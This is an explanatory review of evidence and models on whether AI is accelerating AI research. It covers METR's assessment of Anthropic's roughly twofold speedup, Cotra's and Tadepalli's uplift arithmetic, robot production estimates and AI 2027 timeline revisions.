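Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures it will take as its models improve, includes a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes the threshold's two conditions. Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating AI R&D rather than faster growth in compute or other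 inputs.

In August 2026 Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa compares this with the private version, where Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure was above 2. METR calculated from the private data that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

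METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models the company had on 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic has since told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, thinks the company has already met it.

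The available measurements can't settle this, because the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, which is far too wide to show whether the true figure is above or below 2. METR also uses a different comparison period from the policy, which refers to the *fastest* sustained rate before AI contributed much. If Anthropic once sustained a faster pace than its average between March 2024 and October 2025, a doubling on METR's measure falls short of a doubling on the policy's.

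The factor of 2 is not special in the theory of takeoff. Progress could settle permanently at three times its old rate, or become self-accelerating at only 1.5 times. The threshold is useful because it commits the company to paying attention at a stated point, and a company can reasonably act on it without proof that the exact number is right.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold uplift

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must be making researchers much more than twice as fast.

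The first is that researchers improve algorithms, which are only part of progress. METR found no faster growth in training compute, the other part, so better algorithms have to supply all of the extra speed. If they normally supply a share *s* of progress, then for progress as a whole to double, they must improve faster by this factor:

1 + 1/s

Algorithms have to improve 3 times as fast if they supply half of progress, and 2.5 times as fast if they supply two thirds. Cotra estimates 2.5 to 3 but widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are both uncertain.

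Researchers' labour, in turn, is only one input to better algorithms, because they also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

rate of software progress = constant × √labour × √experiment compute

If AI multiplies only labour, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup in software. A speedup of 2 to 3 times therefore requires 4 to 9 times as much labour.

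Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Suppose research labour had to double every year to keep progress steady, and hiring supplied that doubling. At twice the pace, labour has to double every six months, but hiring still doubles it only once a year, so AI has to supply the rest. An uplift of 6 at the start would have to reach about 8.5 after six months and 12 after a year to hold progress at its new speed. Allowing for this, Cotra arrives at an uplift of roughly 10, and says the true figure could be substantially higher or lower.

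A tenfold uplift in Cotra's sense is like putting everyone at Anthropic in a bubble where ten days pass for each day outside. This is a bigger gain than giving each researcher nine assistants, because no work is duplicated. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speedup by hiring any number of people.

Her figure depends heavily on the square in the second step, which assumes that labour can replace compute fairly easily. If the two were strong complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, even unlimited labour would only double research effort. AI could not then have made software improve 2.5 times as fast just by speeding up researchers. So if METR's estimate is right, either labour can replace compute more easily than that or Anthropic's researchers also got more chips.

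### The role of research compute

Karthik Tadepalli thinks that they did get more chips. He points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) that if AI lets researchers write and launch experiments much faster, the company has a strong incentive to give them more compute to run those experiments on. He starts from a formula of Greenblatt's that is very close to Cotra's:

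software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes labour *K* times as productive and the company also gives its researchers *K* times the compute, software progress becomes K^0.55 × K^0.45, or *K* times as fast. Measured in doublings, labour accounts for 55% of the gain and compute for 45%. METR credited AI with 80% of Anthropic's speedup. Since 55% of that is 44%, Tadepalli concludes that AI's own share is less than half.

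The table shows how large an uplift would make software improve 2.5 times as fast, according to his formula. These figures don't account for easy ideas running out. "Extra" compute means compute beyond what researchers would have had at the old rate of growth.

| Extra research compute | Uplift needed from AI | AI's share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5.3 times | 100% |
| 1.5 times | 3.8 times | 80% |
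| 1.8 times | 3.3 times | 71% |
| 2.5 times | 2.5 times | 55% |

Cotra's calculation belongs in the first row (her equal weights would make the uplift 6.25), and Tadepalli's in the last. They disagree about how many chips Anthropic's researchers have been given, though they agree almost entirely about how research works. Anthropic could settle the disagreement by publishing the figures.

METR ruled out faster growth in *training* compute, but a company can keep that on its old trend while using much more compute for experiments. Anthropic has had more compute to distribute. Josh You puts its spending on compute and infrastructure at $433 million in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. But some of that growth came before October 2025, and some of the compute goes to serving customers. Only a rise in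 research compute above its earlier trend would support Tadepalli's explanation.

There are good reasons to think research compute rose by less than Tadepalli assumes. Each additional chip may cost more than the last, because the company has to outbid other buyers or take chips from paying customers. The company also needs time to change its plans. By the formula, AI would get 80% of the credit if research compute, measured in doublings, had made a little under a third of the adjustment Tadepalli expects. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of Tadepalli's post, reports that he finds such a slow adjustment implausible after a full year, since frontier companies think all the time about how to divide their compute.

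METR and Tadepalli may also mean different things by AI's share. Suppose Anthropic bought extra research chips only because AI had given its researchers more experiments to run. Without AI, the company would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra chips, so in one sense AI caused the whole gain, even though the gain would have been much smaller without the chips.

Tadepalli's way of counting is more useful for the question of a software intelligence explosion, because that scenario assumes a fixed stock of chips. In the last row of the table, without the extra research compute, software would improve about 1.7 times as fast as before instead of 2.5 times. If algorithms supply two thirds of progress, the overall speedup would fall from 2 times to about 1.4 times. His argument also bears on Anthropic's threshold, whose second condition excludes acceleration from compute.

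### What staff and companies report

Cotra is somewhat reassured that Anthropic's staff give a figure close to hers. In October 2026 they said that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their work. But the number comes from informal Slack polls, answered with emoji reactions, and METR treated it as very loose evidence. Under Cunningham and colleagues' rough condition, self-sustaining acceleration would have required a gain of nearly that size from Opus 4.8, though a stronger model would have to provide an even larger one.

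Surveys of this kind tend to overstate the speedup because people notice the tasks that have become faster more than the ones that haven't. Suppose a researcher's project used to take four days of coding, four days of waiting for experiments and two days of thinking. If coding becomes 12 times as fast, the researcher may honestly report a twelvefold gain, but the whole project still takes more than six days, so it is about 1.6 times as fast.

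AI also changes which work people choose to do. A researcher who tries twelve ideas in the time one used to take has, by one measure, done twelve times the work. But if the researcher would previously have skipped the eleven additional ideas as unpromising, they are probably worth much less than the first.

An earlier Anthropic survey reported a fourfold gain in productivity. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt objects that the answers mostly reflect people's impressions and don't correspond to any definite notion of uplift. If he believed the figure, he would expect powerful AI much sooner. METR (2026) criticised another survey, in Anthropic's February risk report, for its small sample, coarse answer options and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR has previously found that people answering such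 surveys are poorly calibrated.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned people to different models. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far on one optimisation task as people using Opus 4.6 got in eight. Random assignment makes this comparison more reliable, but it covers only one task.

Counts of code are objective, but it is hard to infer from them how much more research gets done. Anthropic's engineers each contributed eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had between 2021 and 2024. Anthropic warns that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it ignores the quality of the code. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, applied several standard economic models to the eightfold increase, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers'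 output. He had to assume that each line was as good and as concise as before, and some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised this work and Anthropic's own models rated it, so the exact figure is doubtful. The increase is more informative, provided the models rated both months the same way.

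Even if the 26% figure is accurate, it is compatible with very different speedups. If Claude did 26% of the work and gave no help with the rest, people could get through only about 1.35 times as much as before. To reach Cotra's tenfold uplift, Claude would also have to make people far faster at the other 74%, and a measure of who leads the work doesn't show whether it does.

OpenAI reports that the share of its research compute going to AI coding work rose a hundredfold in six months. This is harder still to interpret, because it depends on the starting share, which could have been anything up to 1%. A rise from 0.01% to 1% would be fast growth in a minor use of compute, while a rise from 0.5% to 50% would mean that OpenAI had transformed how it does research.

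Revenue is an outside check on whether customers find the models more useful, but a company's revenue can also grow because it takes customers from competitors. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that Anthropic's revenue tripled in the first three months of the year, which is an annualised rate of 81 times. Part of that growth came from competitors' customers, so Todd proposes watching whether Anthropic can keep up its long-run growth of about tenfold a year once it has most of the market.

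### What a year of faster progress can show

A doubling in pace could come from a single large jump, from a lasting rise to a new steady rate, or from the early part of a continuing acceleration. These paths have very different implications but can produce the same total progress over one year. The table shows progress in years at the old pace, with each path assumed to reach 1.9 after twelve months. On the first path, a jump worth 0.9 years comes in the fifth month. On the third, the pace starts at 1.3 times the old rate and rises by 0.4 every quarter.

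| Months since the change | One jump, then the old pace | Steady pace of 1.9 | Pace that keeps rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.48 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 1.40 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.28 |
| 12 | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| 24 | 2.90 | 3.80 | 5.40 |

Mowshowitz notes that the scores of Anthropic's public models alone could be consistent with a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview and otherwise unchanged progress, but the scores of its unreleased models do not fit that pattern. Outsiders who saw only the released models would have had a much weaker case that the trend had changed.

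The other two paths are much harder to tell apart because at these checkpoints they differ by at most about ten weeks of progress at the old pace, a gap that uncertainty about AECI scores could easily hide. By the end of the second year, the gap is more than a year and a half. Cotra assumes that the acceleration compounds when she warns that superintelligence could come within a year. METR's benchmark data are consistent with compounding but don't show it.

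METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the coming year, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). This is some evidence against an early stall, though Anthropic redacted the supporting analysis. If Tadepalli is right, one reason there is no bottleneck is that Anthropic can keep buying chips.

Even a second year of rising speed would not establish self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic is still hiring and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. Its models might also be improving quickly on tasks with clear answers but much more slowly on open-ended research, and AECI would mostly measure the faster progress. A stronger test would compare each rise in the pace with the growth in researchers and research compute over the same months. If the pace kept rising by more than those inputs or a new training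 method could explain, the case for a self-sustaining loop would be much harder to dismiss.

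## Robots, chip factories and the wider economy

AI could also speed up its own progress by increasing the supply of chips, which is assumed to be fixed in a software intelligence explosion. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill, describes separate feedback loops for AI that writes better AI software, AI that designs better chips and AI that builds more chips. The paper calls the combination of all three a full-stack intelligence explosion. Progress could therefore accelerate even if better software on existing chips soon reached diminishing returns. This would take longer than acceleration through software alone, because it requires building chips, factories and power stations.

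### Better chips and the money to buy them

According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, each doubling of investment in chip research has made semiconductors more than five times as good. That is a return to research of about 2.5, twice Davidson and Houlden's central guess of 1.2 for software. But a high return doesn't shorten the time a factory takes to make each new generation of chips.

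AI companies already sell their models' work, spend the money on more chips, and use those chips to make and run models that bring in more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can speed up progress at a company even if AI has little effect on the economy as a whole.

According to 2025 figures from 80,000 Hours, leading companies' computing power has multiplied by three to four each year and their revenue by four to five. Better algorithms as well as more chips helped to earn that revenue, so its faster growth doesn't show that chips alone can pay for their own growth. Effective compute, which counts both chips and algorithms, has grown about tenfold a year, so revenue has risen by only about 57% with each doubling of effective compute. At that rate, doubling the number of chips would not earn enough to pay for the next doubling unless chips also became cheaper.

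### How weak loops can sustain each other

A feedback loop too weak to keep accelerating on its own may do so when combined with others. In the model that Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) present in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, progress in one field makes research in other fields more productive, and higher output funds more research. Growth accelerates if the combined strength of these effects outweighs diminishing returns.

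For example, suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the amount of software progress per year by 0.6%. That amount would have to rise by 1% to keep percentage growth steady, so growth slows if only software improves. Suppose the same is true of chips. Now suppose that each also helps the other, so that a 1% improvement in either one raises yearly progress in the other by 0.5%. When both improve by 1%, yearly progress in each rises by 1.1%, and percentage growth accelerates.

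| How much each helps the other | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings, if the first takes a year |
|---|---|---|
| not at all | 32% longer | 47 years |
| 0.3% | 7% longer | 14 years |
| 0.5% | 7% shorter | 7.5 years |

The help has to be strong enough in both directions. If better chips still added 0.5% to software progress but better software added only 0.3% to chip progress, growth would eventually slow down, because the product of the two effects (0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15) is less than the product of the two shortfalls (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16).

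Cunningham and colleagues apply the same theory to earnings. They put the strength of the loop in which AI improves algorithms at roughly 0.56. The loops through revenue add to this, and acceleration sustains itself if the total exceeds 1. The revenue figures above imply a strength of about 0.65 for the loop in which revenue pays for training compute, which would bring the total to about 1.2. But if human labour has only a third of the weight in research, the 0.56 falls to 0.19 and the total to 0.84. The 0.65 is also a crude guess, since it assumes that better models caused all the growth in revenue and that twice the money buys twice the chips. The revenue loop could plausibly push the total above 1, but the available data can't show whether it does.

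In a simple simulation by Davidson and colleagues, fully automating software research and just 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. Automation levels like these indicate whether growth would accelerate, but how soon people would notice depends on how long it takes to build things.

### Humanoid robots in 2026

People still build and maintain nearly everything that AI runs on. Robots could take over that work, though production of humanoid robots is still very low. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months.

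Nobody has a reliable count of humanoid robot shipments for 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives three estimates for the first half of the year, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives a fourth.

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 worldwide |
| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 worldwide |
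| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance | over 30,000 by Chinese makers alone |
| Head of a Chinese industry body | over 40,000 by China, 97% of the world total |

Those counting humanoids may define them differently. The manufacturer Unitree, for example, excludes wheeled robots from the roughly 18,000 humanoids it says it has built (Gasgoo, *Unitree Robotics rolls out around 18,000 humanoid robots to date*, 2026). The growth rate is a little more certain than the total. Counterpoint's figure is nearly four times its count for the first half of 2025, which again means a doubling about every six months. Forecasters have struggled to keep up with this growth. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that by July, Morgan Stanley had raised its forecast for China's 2026 shipments from 28,000 to 50,000.

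Most of these robots don't do productive work. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that entertainment, research, education and data collection made up more than 60% of Counterpoint's total, and guiding visitors and shoppers made up 19%. Manufacturing accounted for 13% and logistics for 5%, or about 4,000 robots between them. Manufacturers make about 570,000 ordinary robotic arms a year, and Denain and Rivière find that this number takes around eight years to double. Demand for robots as research tools and stage performers could run out long before it reached the millions, so the six-month doubling time is a poor basis for a long-term forecast.

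### Hands, brains and repair bills

Whether humanoid robots become useful soon depends partly on whether their bodies or their brains are holding them back. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee argues that robot bodies, especially the hands, are far behind human ones. A person can pick up a fragile object without crushing it because the human hand has many touch sensors and fine control. Ajeya Cotra thinks the brains are the bigger problem, as she believes they were for self-driving cars.

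History gives Cotra some support. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, notes that people have handled radioactive material with remote-controlled arms since the late 1940s, and have since used remote machines for surgery and underwater construction. Amputees have farmed and welded with a simple hook that has no sense of touch. If a skilled person can do the job through a crude machine, a sufficiently skilled AI should be able to do it too. But people accept the slow work and high costs of remote machines mainly in places they can't go themselves, whereas a factory owner can hire a person instead.

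Lee's stronger objection is that robots are less durable than people. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. Binder calculates that a $30,000 robot could pay for itself in six weeks if it worked around the clock in place of someone who costs $30 an hour. (Unitree's child-sized G1 already sells for about $13,500.) If the $30,000 robot instead worked at half a person's speed for eight hours a day, it would do $120 worth of work a day and take 250 days to pay for itself. If repairs and supervision cost $100 a day, it would take more than four years. The purchase price is already low enough for many jobs, so reliability and speed matter more.

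### How fast a robot workforce could double

Going from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes a little over 13 doublings, so the doubling time makes an enormous difference.

| Doubling time | From 10,000 to 1 million | From 10,000 to 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 6.6 years | 13.3 years |
| 6 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |
| 3 months | 1.7 years | 3.3 years |

The physical limit on the number of robots is much higher still. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Davidson and Hadshar, argues that energy would run short before raw materials. 80,000 Hours cites the paper's estimate that 5% of available solar energy could power 100 trillion robots about as efficient as the human body. Reaching that number from 100 million would take another 20 doublings.

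Parts will be a problem much sooner. A robot's joints need precision gears called reducers, which turn a motor's speed into force. Denain and Rivière calculate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and that a typical humanoid needs six, so the whole supply would be enough for only 500,000 humanoids a year. If humanoid production started from Counterpoint's count for early 2026 and doubled every six months, it would reach that limit around the start of 2028. But reducers are much easier to make than chips, and the limit will rise as suppliers expand. More dexterous hands would lower it, because they need many more joints.

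Building a car or robot factory also takes time. It takes six to nine months in China with unlimited funding, and usually two years or more in the West. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 110 million square feet of factory, equal to roughly 20 of Tesla's largest plants. They assume that factories will soon produce about as many robots per square foot as car plants produce cars. Agility's RoboFab, the robot factory they use as a starting point, currently makes only 150 to 500 robots a year and would have to make about 6,000 to match car plants' output per square foot.

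Denain and Rivière also looked at how much production sped up in past emergencies. American fighter plane production grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with huge government funding. Denain and Rivière think that if robots suddenly became very useful at the end of 2027, the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million, but that making more than 15 million would take unusual luck.

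These estimates leave out robots that build robots. Using robots to assemble other robots would shorten the doubling time only a little, because assembly workers don't limit production. By Denain and Rivière's figures, 40,000 to 120,000 workers could assemble 10 million robots a year, or about 80 to 250 robots per worker. Robots would help much more by building factories and making reducers, and eventually by mining metal and running power stations, but they would have to cope with far more varied places than a factory floor.

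### An economy that builds its own workers

If robots could do all of that work, the whole economy could grow much faster. A workshop with 100 machines might make 100 more each year, after replacing any that wear out. If the number of people who can run them grows by only 3% a year, 97 of the new machines stand idle. If the workshop can also make robot operators, it doubles in size every year.

Binder estimates how fast the real economy could do this from the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. The estimate uses John von Neumann's method for calculating the fastest growth that such an economy could sustain. With the production methods of 2017 and no human labour, output could double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Robots and chips make up such a small part of the total that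 a tenfold rise in their cost would hardly change the estimate. If people consumed half the output instead of reinvesting it, the doubling time would be 20 months.

This industrial explosion would raise the growth rate from about 3% a year to somewhere between 40% and 100%. Growth wouldn't accelerate further in Binder's calculation, because he assumes that technology doesn't improve. He expects the change to build up over several years, because today's economy has few robots and too few of the machine tools that make them. Electricity generation would double in about four years, then again in another two. Prices of physical goods would rise at first, as investors outbid each other for machinery and construction workers.

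Robots may not have to do everything from the start. Davidson and Hadshar describe a first stage in which AI directs human workers, a second in which robots run the factories, and a third based on nanotechnology. Cotra imagines people wearing head cameras and taking instructions from AI through earpieces. Such workers would need much less training, so AI could raise physical output before good robots existed, though the size of the human workforce would limit the increase.

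GATE, an economic model from Epoch AI, shows a more gradual path. It starts when AI can do 10% of economically important tasks and follows the economy as companies reinvest their earnings in computer hardware. 80,000 Hours reports that under the default assumptions, world output doubles within five years and is by then growing 20% a year. After 15 years, it is 30 times its starting size and growing 50% a year. Output never doubles within a year over that period, so this wouldn't count as a fast takeoff by Christiano's test.

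Binder's growth rate depends on there being almost no work that only people can do. He replies that if humans still had to handle one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran out of workers, since everyone could move to the remaining tasks. The arithmetic is right if people can move freely between jobs and places, but Lee points out that the remaining tasks are scattered. A mine in Chile needs someone on site even if robots do 99% of the work. Lee thinks such tasks would need far more than a few thousand people, though he doesn't know whether they would need millions or hundreds of millions. Even hundreds of millions is only a fraction of today's workforce, so this wouldn't prevent rapid growth, but production could stop wherever the right person was missing.

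### The case for slow change

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, whatever it can do in a laboratory. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that inventing a method, building a useful product with it and getting people to change how they work are separate steps, each with its own speed limit. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electricity because owners had to rearrange whole buildings and retrain workers, not just replace a steam engine with a motor. Where mistakes can kill people, regulators and companies expand the use of a new system only as experience shows it to be safe.

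Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against measuring adoption by counting users. They cite an August 2024 survey in which about 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. Those figures are now far out of date, but the distinction between how many people use AI and how much they use it still matters. They later stressed that "normal" doesn't mean unimportant, since electricity and the internet were normal technologies too.

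Robots have so far followed this pattern. Six years before his discussion with Cotra, Starship's small delivery robots seemed to Lee to be about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots are still not common, and he suspects that maintenance and repair costs are the reason. Ten years ago, Waymo's self-driving software already handled 99% of situations correctly. Getting to 99.99% meant removing 99 of every 100 remaining failures, and even now that the cars work, the company needs years to build more of them and get permission to use them. Once a humanoid prototype truly matched a person, Lee would expect it to take another 10 to 20 years before there were 100 million or a billion affordable ones.

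He also worries about knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks. Thousands of people in Taiwan know which settings prevent a particular fault on a particular machine. Cotra replies that companies will have good reason to train AI on these jobs, because AI developers already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. An AI that learns quickly could work out the rest by trial and error. That is plausible for faults that show up within hours, but less so for those that take a whole production run to diagnose.

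### Whether AI companies have to wait

Slow adoption elsewhere doesn't have to slow progress inside an AI company. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop in which AI improves algorithms needs no outside customers, and a company can use a new model in its own research before hospitals or car makers adopt it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger for the wider economy than for a software intelligence explosion. It does apply to the earnings loop, because a company that can't persuade customers to use its models must rely on investors to pay for more chips.

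AI workers may also spread faster than earlier technologies. Binder compares them to skilled employees, whom a business can hire without redesigning itself, and notes that people adopted generative AI faster than personal computers or the internet. This argument is persuasive for office work. But a company can't copy a robot as it can copy software, and electricity is a better comparison for factories that have to change their layout to use robots well, as earlier factories did to use electric motors well.

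Binder doubts that regulation could prevent an industrial explosion, because robot factories would move to whichever state or country allowed them and make it rich. The factories that make the most advanced chips are harder to move. There are very few of them, and the knowledge needed to run them is hard to transfer, so one government's decision could delay chip production everywhere for years.

Power and money may limit AI companies sooner. 80,000 Hours estimated that AI data centres used about 1% of the world's electricity in 2025. If that doubled every year, after six years they would need the equivalent of 64% of the electricity the world now generates. Even in Binder's automated economy, generation only quadruples in about that time, so AI would take 16% of the larger supply. Without robots to build power stations, its share would be much larger.

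The growth in spending can't last long either. Anthropic was spending nearly $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure in late 2026. If that kept growing fourfold annually, it would reach about $2.6 trillion after three years and $41 trillion after five, more than the United States now produces in a year. One company could spend that much only if the economy had already begun to grow far faster than today.

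If the software loop is too weak, AI progress may slow for a while before robots and new factories can speed it up again. 80,000 Hours considers a path like this quite likely. Progress would gradually slow after 2028 as compute became harder to expand, while AI still earned enough to attract investment. Researchers would then overcome the remaining obstacles in the 2030s, and the software loop would start in a world with many more chips and robots.

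## What forecasters and AI researchers expect

In the 80,000 Hours scenario, the software loop starts in the 2030s. In November 2026, the best-known forecasters of an intelligence explosion expected it in 2027. Both dates are consistent with the data because nobody has yet seen an AI company run without human researchers, so every forecast depends heavily on judgement.

### The milestones of AI 2027

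According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Tom Davidson's 2023 model estimated how much compute human-level AI would need by comparing it with the human brain. He divided AI research into many tasks and guessed how much more effective compute AI would need to go from doing 20% of them to doing all of them. With his settings, the model predicted roughly human-level AI in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he assumed, and with newer figures the same model gives a date in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

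*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes an intelligence explosion in 2027. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered that the most likely year, but his median estimate was already 2028 at publication. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, a co-author describes the scenario as roughly 80th percentile for speed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) calculated the speed of the explosion separately, in *Takeoff Forecast*. They assumed that an AI as good as the best human coder would exist in March 2027, and that training compute would not grow after that. They estimated how long people would take to get from each milestone to the next without AI's help, then how much AI would speed up the work.

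| Milestone | Software research speeds up by | Time to next milestone without AI | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder: matches the best coder, but faster and in many copies | 5 times | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher: the same for all AI research | 25 times | 19 years | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher: as far above the best researcher as twice the gap between the best and the median | 250 times | 95 years | November 2027 |
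| Superintelligence: a similar lead over the best humans at every intellectual task | 2,000 times | – | April 2028 |

By these medians, people would need 118 years to reach all the milestones without help from AI. A constant fivefold speedup would cut that to almost 24 years, and a constant 25-fold speedup to almost five. The forecast is about one year only because each milestone greatly speeds up the research that follows.

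The evidence for those speedups is thin. To get the 25-fold figure, Kokotajlo and Lifland started from a poll of six AI safety researchers about working with less compute, and adjusted it for companies whose research needs more. They concluded that researchers who thought 30 times as fast would make progress only seven times as fast. They guessed that having 30 times as many researchers would triple that, and estimated that making them all as good as the best would multiply it by a further 2.5. The 2.5 came from asking eight acquaintances who worked or had worked at AI companies. Their median answer was that a company with only its best researchers would progress 6.25 times as fast as one with only median researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed that a real company is halfway between the two, which gives 2.5, the square root of 6.25. They then reduced the result because copies of one AI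 share blind spots, and arrived at 26.

Adjusted results from a survey of five company employees led to an estimated speedup of 24 times. Multiplying separate guesses about each source of speedup gave 417 times, which the forecasters rejected as too high. The later figures of 250 and 2,000 times come from extrapolating opinions about human researchers far beyond the human range.

Forecasters at the company FutureSearch expected slower progress, with the step from superhuman coder to superhuman researcher taking 0.55 years instead of 0.3, and the next step taking a year instead of 0.3. Kokotajlo and Lifland's own 80% range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to beyond 2100, so under their forecast the explosion may well stall. They later added a disclaimer that the forecast relies substantially on intuition.

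### How the dates moved

In December 2025 the group replaced its earlier calculations with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. AI first automates coding, then acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them, and finally improves itself without people. In the last stage, progress can accelerate through better taste alone if taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find. Whether r is above 1 depends on the same comparison, except that the gains there come from adding researchers rather than improving them.

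With Lifland's settings, the model gave a 26% chance that superintelligence would arrive within a year of coding being automated, and a 43% chance that it would arrive within three years. Using his own judgement, he raised these to 30% and 60%. He raised the three-year figure mainly because the model leaves out AI's effect on chip production and the wider economy.

The new model put the automation of coding three to five years later than the old one, mainly because the group now assumed that AI would speed up research less before full automation. New data had little effect. The group also found an error in a graph it had published with *AI 2027*. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) takes this error into account when comparing the scenario with actual events.

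The forecast dates then moved earlier again. The table gives medians for an "automated coder", an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. This milestone is easier to reach than the superhuman coder in *AI 2027*.

| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | mid-2028 | earlier by a similar amount |
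| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

*Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) attributed the April change mostly to the rapid growth of time horizons. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need from three years to one.

In August the group added a method that doesn't depend on time horizons. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) assumes that the gain in coding speed from AI, measured as uplift minus one, grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift from an automated coder at 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings and gives a date of May 2028. If uplift were already 4 and the gain doubled every three and a half months, as Anthropic's staff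 surveys suggested, reaching 19 would take about nine months.

They also changed the model to include the time it takes to train a new AI before anyone can benefit from better algorithms. This lowered the model's estimate of how likely very fast takeoffs are.

### The revisions of November 2026

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had probably doubled in speed led to a much larger revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. Less than three months before the update, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%.

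All of them now think that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at almost everything before 2028. They used several methods to estimate when the superhuman researcher will arrive.

| Method | Estimated arrival |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in research taste | July or September 2027 |
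| Extend the uplift that Anthropic's staff report | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much R&D it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because these methods rely heavily on METR's assessment and Anthropic's own reports. METR also said it wouldn't be surprised if Anthropic's overall speedup were only a factor of 1.3. If AI accounted for 80% of that speedup, its contribution would be about 1.2, the figure Lifland and colleagues use for May, and much of the surprise would disappear.

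Cotra wrote in the same week that the "naive extrapolation" pointed to superintelligence within a year. She cautioned against taking this literally by making it conditional on acceleration compounding and calling her estimate of the current uplift very uncertain. The result also depends heavily on the form of the extrapolation, as a calculation with AI-driven speedups of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November 2026 shows.

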